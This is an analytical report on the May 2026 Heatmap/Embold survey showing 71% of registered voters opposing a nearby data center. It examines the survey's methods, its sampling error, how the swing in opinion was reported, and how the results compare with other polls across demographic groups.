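# The May 2026 Heatmap survey and the swing of American opinion against new data centers

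## Who ran the survey and what it asked

According to Heatmap Pro, a business that sells information about local opposition to energy and data center projects, 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their homes, up from 42% nine months earlier. The technology news site Gizmodo reported the figures on June 3, 2026, in *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*.

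A data center is a building full of computer servers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Companies have operated them for decades without attracting much notice. AI has made them larger and more numerous, because training an AI system and answering its users both take a great deal of computing, and the largest data centers now use as much electricity as a city. Gizmodo attributed the building rush to growing use of AI and the expectation of more, and noted that most of the projects were going to rural communities. Heatmap reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration considers data centers necessary to beat China in the AI race. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that Google is investing $15 billion in a data center in New Florence, Missouri, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, directly across from the site where Amazon has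 proposed another.

### Heatmap and its data business

Heatmap News is an American climate and energy outlet that describes its journalism as independent and reader-funded. It also owns Heatmap Pro, whose customers mostly want to build the kinds of projects that protesters oppose. Heatmap Pro keeps a database of opposition to clean energy projects in every US county, along with data center development, restrictive local ordinances and moratoriums (temporary legal halts to approving or building projects). It uses the database to forecast whether people in a given county or zip code will support or resist a project, and sells the forecasts as risk reports. Its sales page lists executives, development teams and project finance among the intended users, and offers them advice on which messages are most likely to win local approval.

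For example, Heatmap reported that SpaceX wants to build a data center in Cochise County, Arizona, which Heatmap Pro rates as "high risk" for local opposition. Heatmap Pro also lists a restrictive ordinance already in force there.

Heatmap advertises analysis of its "proprietary polling and forecasting data" to paying subscribers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject of its own survey. Its forecasts of local opposition are worth more when developers fear that opposition, and a sudden turn in opinion makes last year's forecast out of date. This interest is a reason to check the survey, but not enough to dismiss it. Heatmap Pro also has a motive to measure opposition accurately, because developers who choose sites using an exaggerated forecast lose money. Gallup, polling separately that spring, found nearly the same level of opposition.

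Heatmap sometimes presents its polls as the work of a data company and sometimes as the work of a newsroom. In February its reporter credited the numbers to an "energy intelligence platform". By November, Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) was describing an October survey question about cash payments to residents as probably the first independent poll on that idea by a news organization. "Independent" is fair if it means that no developer or protest group wrote the questions, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that Heatmap had no stake in the topic.

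### Embold Research

Heatmap hired Embold Research, which belongs to the polling company Change Research, to do the interviewing. Mike Greenfield, a data scientist, and Pat Reilly, a political professional, founded Change Research in 2017, after most of the polling industry had failed to foresee Donald Trump's election. Change Research polls for campaigns, political committees and advocacy organizations. In 2021 it launched Embold, which Change Research's *Embold Research* calls a nonpartisan unit, to serve newsrooms, local governments, charities and businesses with the same methods. Greenfield is now Embold's chief executive, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

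Embold works for clean energy companies that want public support for their projects, so it shares some of Heatmap Pro's market. It is also close to its client. In a testimonial on Change Research's *Your trusted partner for research beyond politics*, Heatmap's co-founder Randy Siegel writes that the Embold team "feels like an extension of our team".

Embold adjusts its samples to correct for having too many Democrats. Readers might also worry about political bias because InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative watchdog group, lists the liberal podcast Pod Save America among the outlets for which Change Research has polled. But in Embold Research's *Internal Energy Poll* (2025), a separate national survey from August 2025, the adjusted sample contained 47% Trump voters and 44% Harris voters, which is about what a sample of registered voters should contain after the 2024 election. That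 adjustment would not correct for a loaded question, so the wording has to be checked separately.

### The question

Embold began with a sentence of explanation. It told respondents that these buildings "are facilities that house the servers that power the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence." Then came the question, which Heatmap printed in its report on the February survey:

"Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?"

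Respondents could support or oppose the idea, either strongly or less strongly, and Heatmap combines the two levels on each side. In February, 28% supported it, 52% opposed it, and 20% took neither side. Embold Research normally offers five answers to questions of this type (strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose, not sure), and Heatmap's figures are consistent with that scale.

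Some explanation of data centers was necessary, because 18% of the registered voters in Embold's August 2025 energy poll had seen or heard nothing recently about data centers being built. The sentence Embold wrote for Heatmap is mild. It ties data centers to the internet and to apps, which nearly everybody uses, and leaves out electricity, water and noise, as well as jobs and tax revenue. A pollster seeking opposition would more likely have used the harsher wording from Embold's energy poll, which reminded people that data centers need a large amount of electricity before asking how concerned they were about prices. The mention of artificial intelligence could have put some people off, but when Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) compared wordings with and without it, answers about local construction barely differed.

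The question's phrase "near where you live" is vague. Embold gave no distance, so one person may have pictured the next field and another the far side of the county. Most were picturing a hypothetical data center. Fortune (2026) reported that only 23% of Americans think there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who know for sure. Yet an April Pew Research Center report, which Fortune cites, found that about 38% live within five miles of one. Either many people don't know there is a data center nearby, or they don't consider five miles near. In both cases, the Heatmap question measures how people react to the prospect of a data center, and the answers should not be read as complaints from people who already live beside one.

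Below, "local opposition" means the share of respondents who say they would oppose a data center near where they live. It doesn't measure what people think of data centers nationally, since someone may want the United States to build hundreds of them and still not want one nearby.

Heatmap first asked voters the question in August 2025 and repeated it in February and May 2026. Heatmap's Robinson Meyer (2026) writes in *The Backlash to the Boom* that in the May round, or wave, Embold also asked voters what was driving up electricity costs, what AI would do to their own lives and to society, and whether they would support a nationwide moratorium on new data centers.

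### How Embold reached voters

For the May wave, Embold surveyed 4,118 registered voters in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., between May 15 and May 28. It texted people a link to an online questionnaire, a method called text-to-web. The phone numbers come from the voter file, which lists everyone on the electoral roll with details such as age and address. In another survey, for the Pell Center (2026), a research institute at Salve Regina University, Embold's texts linked to a questionnaire on the commercial site SurveyMonkey.

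Embold Research's *Methodology* (2025) reports that for a national poll in December 2025, Embold recruited 1,257 of the 1,765 respondents by text and the other 508 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Heatmap's notice for the May wave mentions only texts. The difference matters a little when comparing surveys, since people who tap an advertisement while scrolling may not resemble people who answer a text.

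The people who answer a poll never match the electorate exactly, so pollsters weight the results, counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose people under 35 make up a quarter of registered voters but only an eighth of respondents. The pollster then counts each of their answers twice and everyone else's slightly less than once. Embold Research weighted its August 2025 energy poll by age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, region, 2024 presidential vote, and whether respondents lived in urban or rural places.

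Weighting can restore the right number of older rural Trump voters, but it cannot correct the results if those who tapped the link were angrier about data centers than those who deleted the message. In that case, every wave would somewhat overstate opposition. As long as this bias stayed about the same size, it would largely cancel out when comparing waves, which makes the rise from 42% to 71% more reliable than either number alone. The comparison would suffer only if anger about data centers had made people more likely to reply by May than they were in August.

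### "Americans" and registered voters

Nearly everyone who reported the result described it as a finding about Americans rather than registered voters. Gizmodo did so throughout its article, Futurism wrote of "seven in ten Americans", and Rob Thubron's TechSpot article was headlined *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Heatmap's own articles also say "Americans" in the text, but "registered voters" in the method note at the end.

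Registered voters tend to follow politics more closely than other adults, which could matter for a subject so much in the news. In a national poll of adults in April 2026, Marquette Law School (2026) found that 51% of registered voters followed politics most of the time, compared with 20% of unregistered adults, who made up about a fifth of the sample.

The survey left out unregistered adults, so the headlines were imprecise, but they were probably not far wrong. If only half of unregistered adults opposed a data center near their home, the figure for all adults would be about 67% instead of 71%, a real difference but still a clear majority. Gallup's poll covered all adults, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven in ten of them did not want an AI data center near them.

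### Net support, swing and margin of error

Reports on the survey use three measures, and some of them use the measures wrongly.

Net support is the percentage in support minus the percentage opposed, so it is negative when opponents outnumber supporters. In Heatmap's February wave, 28% were in support and 52% were opposed, so net support was −24.

Swing is the change in net support, in percentage points, between two surveys that asked the same question. If net support for the road goes from +10 in one year to −20 in the next, the swing is 30 points against it. A person who moves from support to opposition counts twice, once for leaving one side and once for joining the other, so swings look large compared with ordinary changes in a percentage. Heatmap wrote in June that the public had "swung 49 points against data centers". Thubron misreported this as a 49-point decline in public support,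 which is impossible because support started at only 43%.

The word "swing" can also hide a rise in opposition. When Heatmap published its next wave in August 2026, NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported that opposition had "swung 33 points in a year". That figure counts only the rise in the share opposed, from 42% to about 75%, and leaves out the fall in support. A reader who compared 33 with June's 49 would conclude that the backlash had eased over the summer, when local opposition had gone up.

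The margin of sampling error is the most that chance in drawing the sample would usually move a result. If 60% of a sample of a town's residents favor a new road and the margin is 3 points, a survey of the whole town would most likely find between 57% and 63% in favor. For a purely random sample, the margin in percentage points is at most about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people surveyed, which gives 1.5 for 4,118 people. Heatmap gave 1.6 for May, and the difference is about what one would expect from an allowance for weighting. This margin applies to a single percentage. The margin on net support is wider, because a sample that happens to include too many opponents usually includes too few supporters. The margin on a swing is wider still, because a swing compares two samples.

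The formula assumes that chance alone decided who took part, but people choose whether to answer a text-to-web survey. Embold acknowledges this by calling the figure for its own energy poll a "modeled" margin of error. The margin also leaves out any effect of question wording. Marquette Law School warns that sampling error is "only one of many potential sources of error" in its polls, and the same is true of Heatmap's. Still, chance cannot explain the May result, because a 29-point rise in local opposition is many times larger than any change chance would produce in samples of this size.

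## How opinion stood from March 2025 to April 2026

In March 2025, Change Research, Embold's parent company, asked registered voters whether they supported building data centers across the United States, in their local area, and on property near their homes. Just over half supported building in their local area, and about a quarter opposed it. Change Research asked again in December 2025 and in the first week of April 2026, more than a month before Heatmap's May wave began. By the April survey, opponents of local construction outnumbered supporters by more than two to one.

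The table gives the share in support and the share opposed, with net support in brackets.

| Where the data centers would go | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% to 14% (+51) | 45% to 42% (+3) | about 36% to 53% (−17) |
| In the local area | 51% to 26% (+25) | 36% to 52% (−16) | 25–26% to 65% (about −40) |
| On property near home | 37% to 40% (−3) | 23% to 64% (−41) | 17–18% to 73–74% (about −56) |

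Some April figures are ranges because Change Research tried two wordings that month.

Net support for local construction fell by 41 points in the nine months to December and by about 24 more in the next four, so the decline was, if anything, speeding up. Change Research interviewed 1,520 voters in December and 2,702 in April. It gives no sample size for March 2025, so that survey's margin of error is unknown, but chance could not produce a 41-point swing even with a sample of only a few hundred people.

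Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) treats Americans' reluctance to live near a data center as a classic case of "not in my backyard". That description fits March 2025, when 65% of voters supported data centers nationally and only 37% supported them near home, much better than it fits April 2026. By then, net support had fallen by 68 points nationally and by about 53 points for data centers near home. The national drop was larger partly because opinion about nearby data centers was already slightly negative and had less room to fall. But voters who objected only to having a data center nearby would have kept supporting construction nationally, and national support dropped from 65% to about 36%.

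Republicans remained more favorable to new data centers than Democrats were. In December, 47% of Republican-leaning voters supported construction in their local area, compared with 24% of Democratic-leaning voters. By April, between 53% and 55% of Republicans opposed it, as did roughly three-quarters of Democrats.

### Heatmap's first two waves

Heatmap's first wave, conducted between Change Research's March and December surveys, found voters almost evenly divided. In its February 2026 article, Heatmap reported 44% in support and 42% opposed, for net support of +2. Later reports, including the one by Pluribus News, give 43% to 42%. For the second wave, Heatmap reported 52% opposed in the same article, while Gizmodo reported 51%. Rounding or a small change in the weighting would explain these differences, which don't affect this report's conclusions.

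Accounts also differ on the date of the first wave. Heatmap's February article placed it "last fall", Brookings in September, and Heatmap's June articles in August. Only August fits the nine months Heatmap counts from the first wave to May. None of these accounts gives the exact days or the number of people Embold interviewed.

The first wave's sample size is missing, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 26-point fall in net support, from +2 to −24. Even if Embold interviewed only 1,000 people in that wave, compared with 2,091 in February, chance would usually move the measured change by no more than about 7 points, assuming both samples were purely random.

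Support dropped by 16 points between the two waves, while opposition rose by only 10. The share on neither side made up the difference, growing from 14% to 20%. Embold questioned different people each time, so the figures cannot show how any individual's view changed, but they are consistent with many supporters becoming doubtful before they became opponents. In Change Research's polling, by contrast, the undecided share on a question about the local area fell from 23% in March 2025 to 12% in December. The share of respondents in Heatmap's survey who strongly opposed a data center nearby grew by nearly half between the first wave and the second.

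Both series show a steep fall, but Change Research and Embold find and weight respondents in similar ways and would probably share any bias, so the two series are not independent evidence of that fall.

### What people had heard

Most voters Change Research surveyed in early 2025 had heard little or nothing about data center construction in their own communities. By late August, 31% of respondents to a separate Embold Research energy poll had heard a lot about new data centers in the United States, and another 34% had heard some.

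The public thus seems to have been paying fairly close attention by the end of the summer, but other pollsters found much less awareness months later. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned project that tests political messages, surveyed 1,000 registered voters from December 4 to 8. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported that most of them had heard little or nothing about new data centers being built in America, and Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* put the share who had heard at least something at 43%. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025), which covered the survey for E&E News, an energy and environment news service, added that only about a quarter of the public had heard even a little about a data center coming to their community.

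Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found that most adults had heard of data centers by January 2026, but only 25% had heard or read a lot about them, while 50% had heard or read a little and 25% nothing at all. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, reported in its *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck* (2026), published in February, that just 11% had heard a lot about data center construction in the country and 43% had heard nothing about construction in their own community.

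Embold probably reached people who follow data centers more closely, which would explain the difference better than a drop in Americans' awareness between August and December. Its August question came after 28 others about energy, and people with no interest in energy may have quit before reaching it. Navigator used a commercial panel, whose members answer surveys on many subjects. The answer choices also differed, since Pew offered nothing between "a lot" and "a little".

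Polls by Global Strategy Group, the company that conducted Navigator's December survey and later worked for Climate Power, are a better guide to the trend. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) reports that by June around 60% of voters were hearing a lot or some about data centers planned or under construction in the United States, up from 43% in Navigator's survey. Only 35% were hearing that much about data centers in their own community. Many more people were therefore hearing about the subject by the middle of 2026, but a large part of the public had formed an opinion about local data centers without hearing much about any local project.

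### Settled views or guesses

People did not seem to have firm opinions in December 2025, since two polls taken over nearly the same days differed by 20 points on how many opposed a data center in their local area. Change Research found 36% in support and 52% opposed. Navigator also found 36% in support, but only 32% opposed, with the other 32% unsure.

A third survey also found many people undecided. YouGov interviewed 2,247 registered voters for Caltech from December 1 to 9, and about a quarter had not made up their minds. Caltech thought this might soon change as local groups became more organized. Part of the gap between Navigator and Change Research may come from the answer choices, if Navigator made "unsure" easier to pick. But answer choices change results this much mainly when people don't hold their opinions firmly. Many people Change Research counted as opponents would probably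 have told Navigator they were unsure.

Early support was also weak. NationofChange reported that only 13% of voters in Heatmap's first wave strongly supported a data center nearby. About 30% supported one less strongly, and they made up roughly seven in ten of all supporters. Most of these people had not thought much about data centers. They had read a sentence about servers that power the internet and had no particular objection.

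In March 2025, support for a hypothetical data center fell steadily as its location moved closer, from 65% for one in the U.S. to 51% for one in the respondent's local area and 37% for one on property near their home. People answering at random would not produce that pattern. Some voters also gave reasons when Change Research invited written comments, and nearly a third of those who wrote something substantive mentioned energy demand. A woman in Memphis said Elon Musk's supercomputer there had been a hot topic for months. An older Republican man was less troubled, and wrote: "Concerns about noise, but important part of the emerging economy."

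Early opinion was evenly split among people who had heard little about data centers, which is closer to indifference than to the "cautiously optimistic" attitude Brookings describes. Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, wrote in June that it doesn't matter whether Americans began by tolerating data centers or by having no opinion about them. It may not matter to a developer facing a hostile town meeting, but it matters a good deal for interpreting the swing, because forming a first opinion is much less remarkable than abandoning an old one. A large part of the swing probably came from people forming a first opinion.

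These opinions were loosely held, and as late as February 2026 several observers thought they could still move in either direction. Aton had called perceptions of the boom "still politically malleable". Bordelon and Miller (2026), in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*, used a POLITICO poll to argue that national opinion was "still up for grabs". E&E News reported that many people in POLITICO's polling would accept a new data center in their area even if it raised their electric bills a bit, and that many admitted they knew little about the facilities. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* found that support rose dramatically when data centers used renewable energy, though Climate Power campaigns for renewable energy and so has an interest in that result.

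Even in Navigator's December survey, which found the least opposition to data centers, the industry's best-known arguments lost to both replies tested against them. The survey gave voters a case for building more data centers that cited jobs, growth and competition with China. Voters preferred, by 44 points, a reply about protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share. They also preferred, by 4 points, a much harsher reply that called for slowing or stopping construction.

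Climate Power's February figures also suggest that opposition was spreading faster than information. In that survey, 37% of voters had heard a lot or some about data center construction in the country, but 52% opposed building near places where people live. So at least 15% of the voters surveyed were opposed even though they had heard at most a little or were unsure what they had heard. A year earlier, such people had often leaned toward support.

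### Events alongside the numbers

As support fell during 2025, large data center projects by Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and companies linked to Musk became visible in communities across the country, and public hearings brought disputes over them into mainstream conversation, according to Change Research. On December 1, four days before Change Research began its December interviews, residents of Saline, Michigan, rallied against a $7 billion data center planned on local farmland, Common Dreams reported. That month a local activist told Fortune (2025) that candidates of both parties now treated opposition to data center expansion as a requirement for running. Fortune also reported that Indiana legislators were publicly praising the state's new data center incentives while privately warning counties about the projects.

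Change Research writes that its polling numbers "followed that arc", which is a statement about timing. Its published results do not compare places with and without new projects, so they cannot show that seeing construction turned people against it.

People who lived far from any building site were also reading about data centers in the news. The blogger Andy Masley, who thinks much of the backlash rests on exaggerated claims, lists widely read stories from 2023 to 2025. The Washington Post wrote about a bottle of water being used for every AI-written email, The New York Times about taps that ran dry after Meta built next door, and Bloomberg about soaring power bills. Still, only 28% of voters in Heatmap's first wave blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*.

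Politicians became more active on the issue in early 2026. Cities including Madison, Wisconsin, and Chandler, Arizona, were rejecting projects by early February, Bordelon and Miller reported. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the first federal moratorium bill, Heatmap reported. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, instead proposed requiring data centers to build their own power plants and stay off the public grid.

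By March 9, state legislators had also introduced moratorium bills in at least 12 of the states then in session, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks state subsidies. New Hampshire's bill would have stopped construction for one year. Oklahoma's would have stopped it until November 2029 to give regulators time to study water, electricity rates and property values. Georgia's would have barred cities and counties from issuing permits until March 2027, and Vermont's would have applied only to AI data centers, until July 2030. Net support for local construction had already fallen by 41 points by early December, so the federal bill and the legislative debates of 2026 came too late to explain that part of the decline.

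President Trump acknowledged in his State of the Union address in late February that many Americans were worried about their electricity bills, and he promised to make major technology companies pay for new power plants to supply their data centers. On the same day, Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, compared halting data center construction to "civilizational suicide".

Embold had conducted Heatmap's second wave earlier that month, so Trump's promise could not have affected its result of 52% opposed. Change Research's April survey, conducted about six weeks after the speech, found opposition to local construction 13 points higher than in December. The promise did not reverse the trend, but these polls cannot show whether opinion would have fallen further without it. Also in April, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four city council members who had backed a $6 billion data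 center.

### How much had changed before May

Going by Heatmap's polls alone, much of the turn against data centers came between February and May. Local opposition rose from 42% in August to 52% in February and 71% in May, so about a third of the increase had happened by February. Measured by net support, about half of the change had happened by then.

Change Research's April survey narrows down when opinion shifted. Heatmap's phrase "near where you live" is tighter than Change Research's "in your local area" but looser than its "on property near your home", so Heatmap's results should fall between the other two. They did in the winter, when Heatmap's February net support of −24 lay between Change Research's December figures of −16 and −41. If the same was true in early April, Heatmap would have found between 65% and 74% opposed. Even at 65%, 23 of the 29 points would have come before the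 May wave.

Other pollsters' results differ on when the change ended. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reported that Gallup found seven in ten opposed in early March, which would put nearly all of the change before spring. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose another 12 points after its March survey. Change Research's figures are the better guide because its surveys repeated the same questions and used methods close to Heatmap's. They suggest that about four-fifths of the rise in local opposition, and possibly all of it, had happened by the first week of April.

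## The May 2026 result, the size of the swing and the groups behind it

In the second half of May 2026, 71% of registered voters said they would oppose a data center near where they live, and 21% said they would support one, Pluribus News reported. Strong opponents made up 55% of respondents, and another 16% were somewhat opposed. In February, total opposition was 52%, lower than the share who were strongly opposed in May.

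Heatmap's first three waves came out as follows.

| Wave | Support | Oppose | Neither | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43% | 42% | 15% | +1 |
| February 2026 | 28% | 52% | 20% | −24 |
| May 2026 | 21% | 71% | 8% | −50 |

The small differences between published figures for the earlier waves change the size of each swing by a point at most.

Between February and May, opposition rose by 19 points while support fell by only 7. The other 12 points came from the group on neither side, which had grown between the first two waves. Few undecided voters were left, so opposition could not rise much further unless people who still supported a data center nearby changed their minds.

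### The published figure of 49 points

Heatmap reported a nine-month swing of 49 points, slightly less than its own percentages imply. Opposition rose 29 points, from 42% to 71%, and support fell 22 points, from 43% to 21%. Net support therefore fell from +1 to −50, a swing of 51 points, or 52 if August support was 44%.

The 49 figure comes from Heatmap's June 2 article, which Futurism quotes. Meyer repeated the main results in a newsletter three days later but left out the 49. None of the news sites that reported the number shows how Heatmap arrived at it.

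Rounding could just about account for the difference, since each published percentage can be off by up to half a point. If the exact August figures were almost 42.5% on both sides, and the exact May figures were about 21.5% in support and 70.5% opposed, the swing would be 49 points. Meyer's newsletter does give May opposition as 70%, which would fit an exact figure near 70.5%. But all four exact figures would have to be close to a rounding boundary, each on the side that helps explain the difference.

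A simpler possibility is that someone at Heatmap mistook net support in May for the change since August. With 70% opposed and 21% in support, net support was −49, and a writer who thought opinion was evenly split in August might have reported that figure as the change. This is a guess that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the coverage.

The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion about public opinion. Support alone fell by 22 points, about half its August level, not by the 49 points Thubron reported.

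### Sampling error in the swing

To see how much of a swing chance could produce, give each respondent a score of +1 for supporting a data center nearby, −1 for opposing one and 0 for neither. The average score is net support. Its margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √((s + o − (s − o)²) / n)

where s and o are the shares supporting and opposing, written as fractions, and n is the number of people surveyed. The expression s + o − (s − o)² is the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the typical error that chance introduces into the average. Multiplying by 1.96 widens that to a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of random samples.

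The margin is 3.7 points for February (s = 0.28, o = 0.52, n = 2,091) and 2.5 points for May (s = 0.21, o = 0.71, n = 4,118). Errors in two separate samples are as likely to offset each other as to add up, so the margin on the change is √(3.7² + 2.5²), or about 4.5 points, which is less than the sum of the two. Net support fell by 26 points between the waves, plus or minus 4.5.

Heatmap's stated margin of error for May includes an allowance for weighting. An allowance of the same size would raise the margin on the change from 4.5 to about 4.7 points. The margin would have to be almost six times as large before chance could explain the whole change.

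If Embold interviewed only 1,000 people in August, the 51-point swing over the full nine months has a margin of error of about 6 points, three times the difference between 51 and the published figure of 49.

A change in who chose to answer is a more serious worry than chance. Opponents may have become keener to reply to a text message about data centers. For that alone to produce May's result, with nobody changing their mind since February, opponents would have had to become about 1.8 times as likely to answer as before, relative to supporters, and about 3.4 times as likely relative to people on neither side. A shift that large in three months is hard to believe when the same company was using the same method, but a much smaller one is quite possible and could have added a few points to the swing.

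### The most opposed groups

Among the groups whose May figures the press reported, voters aged 18 to 34 were the most opposed. Gizmodo reported that 80% of them were opposed, while Futurism reported 83% from the same survey. Neither site explains its number. Heatmap may have used two slightly different age brackets (Meyer writes of adults "younger than 34"), or one site may have miscopied the figure.

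The conflict between the sites' figures for voters under 35 remains unresolved, but it matters little. If about 900 of the respondents were under 35, the margin of error for that group would be nearly 3 points. If people under 35 make up between a fifth and a quarter of registered voters, between 67% and 69% of those aged 35 and over were opposed, whichever site is right. Young voters were between 11 and 16 points more opposed than older voters, who were also opposed by a wide margin.

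Other pollsters disagree about this age gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 70% of adult citizens under 30 opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. The survey covered 1,320 adult citizens and ran from June 16 to July 19. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), based on about 3,200 adults, also describes opposition as intense among the young and reports that most people in every age group were opposed. But Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, based on a survey from March 2 to 18, found no meaningful difference in total opposition by age.

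Gallup may have asked too early, since young people could have turned against data centers in the two months between the end of its survey and the start of Heatmap's May wave. Gallup's sample might also have been too small to reveal a modest gap. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 adults for a survey of this kind. If 200 of them were under 35, a difference between young and old would need to reach about 7 points to stand out clearly from chance. Gallup could easily have missed a gap of 5 points, but it would probably have noticed one as large as Heatmap's.

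The answer choices could matter too. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did. Nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side. If older people are more likely to choose a middle answer when offered one, Annenberg would find an age gap where Gallup found none. This explanation works less well for Heatmap's result, because only 8% of voters in the May wave were on neither side.

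A Global Strategy Group poll for Climate Power (2026), which surveyed 2,070 registered voters between April 9 and 19, found the opposite age pattern. Data centers had a net favorability of −5 among seniors and +15 among young men. But the poll measured opinion of data centers in general, and young men may view them favorably while still opposing one near their homes.

Annenberg's survey gives that reading some support. Among people who used AI many times or almost every day, 29% expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet the two groups hardly differed on local data centers, which 60% of the heavy users and 64% of the nonusers opposed. Young men are also only half of young people, and women tend to be more hostile to data centers. In Gallup's March survey, 55% of women strongly opposed one in their area, compared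 with 43% of men. *Americans Divided On New Data Centers*, from The Common Sense, reports a poll that asked whether new data centers were good or bad. The net rating was −37 among women and −14 among men.

By early summer, young people were probably more opposed than older people to having a data center nearby, since Heatmap, Annenberg and the University of Virginia all found this when they asked about local construction. The size of the gap is much less certain.

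### Party and presidential vote

Futurism reported that 78% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 63% of 2024 Donald Trump voters in Heatmap's May survey opposed a data center nearby. At most 37% of the Trump voters could have supported one, so opponents outnumbered supporters in that group by at least 26 points.

The party gap is more consistent across polls than the age gap. In April, Change Research found a gap of about 20 points between Democrats and Republicans on local construction. Annenberg's summer survey found 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed, a 15-point gap. Heatmap found the same gap between Harris and Trump voters. The polls differ on independents. Annenberg found 53% of them opposed, about the same as Republicans, while the University of Virginia found them between the two parties.

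Gallup found that majorities in every party group opposed data centers, but the strength of their opposition varied widely. In March, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Republican opponents are thus more likely than Democratic ones to be mildly opposed, which could matter in a county where a developer hopes to change minds.

The gap between the parties was smaller on a more cautious question. From June 1 to 4, Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 registered voters whether local governments should be careful about approving data centers or encourage them. WHK Radio's *Poll* reports that 58% of Republicans, 65% of Democrats and 64% of independents chose caution, while 27% of Republicans preferred encouragement. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) described the answers as similar across parties, ages and regions. With 915 Republicans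 and 1,013 Democrats in the sample, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is a little over 4 points, so the 7-point gap is probably real, though small. Caution is also easy to endorse, because a voter can want the county to examine a project carefully and still be glad when it is built.

Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that data centers are the issue on which Democrats, Republicans and independents are most likely to agree. "Data centers don't have a partisan friend," he said. That fairly describes surveys in which most people in both parties oppose them, but the parties still differ by 15 to 20 points, which is as large as the difference between young and old in any of these polls.

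### Rural voters and regions

Opposition varied little by region in Heatmap's May wave. Gizmodo reported that it was at least 69% in every region, so even the lowest regional figure was within 2 points of the national one. Gallup had found more variation in March, with 63% opposed in the West, 68% in the East, 75% in the South and 76% in the Midwest. Regional samples in a poll of about 1,000 people are small, with margins of error of around 6 points each, but chance would not usually produce a 13-point difference between the West and the Midwest. Either opposition in the West had risen by May or Embold's respondents there differed from Gallup's.

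Gizmodo also singled out rural voters as especially opposed, without giving a percentage. Heatmap similarly reported that rural voters were almost 10 points more likely than other voters to favor a moratorium.

The best figures on rural opinion come from the February wave, when Heatmap found net support of −8 among Republicans in cities and suburbs and −20 among rural Republicans. Rural Democrats and independents were also more skeptical than urban ones, but by less. Emmet Penney, an energy researcher at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, suggested to Heatmap that city dwellers are used to constant change, while any change stands out in a rural place.

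Heatmap called the divide among Republicans "stark", but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the national swing. Suppose 900 of the 2,091 people in that wave were Republicans, and a third of those lived in rural areas. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would then be about 12 points, as large as the difference itself. A Gallup poll a few weeks later found no meaningful difference in total opposition between urban and rural areas.

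Pew Research Center's April poll found that living near an existing or planned data center made little difference to people's views, so developers' move into rural areas may not make rural voters object more. Two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, while 87% of existing ones are in urban areas, according to Pew findings reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

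Opinion was not overwhelmingly hostile even in rural places where data centers had already caused trouble. Climate Power's April poll included extra interviews in counties where a developer had canceled a project, residents had organized against one, or local government had blocked or restricted construction. Global Strategy Group identified these counties from a Heatmap list. Net opinion of data centers among the 272 rural voters in these counties was −12. The margin of error on that figure is about 10 points, so it shows only that these voters probably leaned against data centers. The poll measured general opinion, and many of them might have answered Heatmap's question about a data center nearby more harshly.

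### Income and attitudes to the environment

Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by race, education or income. Opposition varied most with concern about the environment, more than with age or place of residence. Among adults who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a data center in their area, compared with a smaller majority, 52%, of those who did not. Worry about the supply and cost of energy made less difference, with 73% opposed among those who worried and 65% among those who did not.

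The University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would persuade them to support it, and the median answer rose with income. It was $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year, $25,000 in those earning up to $150,000, and $50,000 in those earning more. This does not show that richer people dislike data centers more, because a given sum is worth less to someone with a high income, who would presumably ask for more to put up with almost anything.

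RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reports that in a June Economist/YouGov poll, no group defined by age, sex, race or ideology favored a data center in its own community. The size of the opposition varied by group.

### The groups that moved most

A group with high opposition in May might not have moved far, since it could have been more opposed than others from the start. Measuring movement requires putting the same question to the same group in two surveys. Heatmap's February article gives figures for Republicans but none by age or 2024 vote, so it provides no baseline for those breakdowns.

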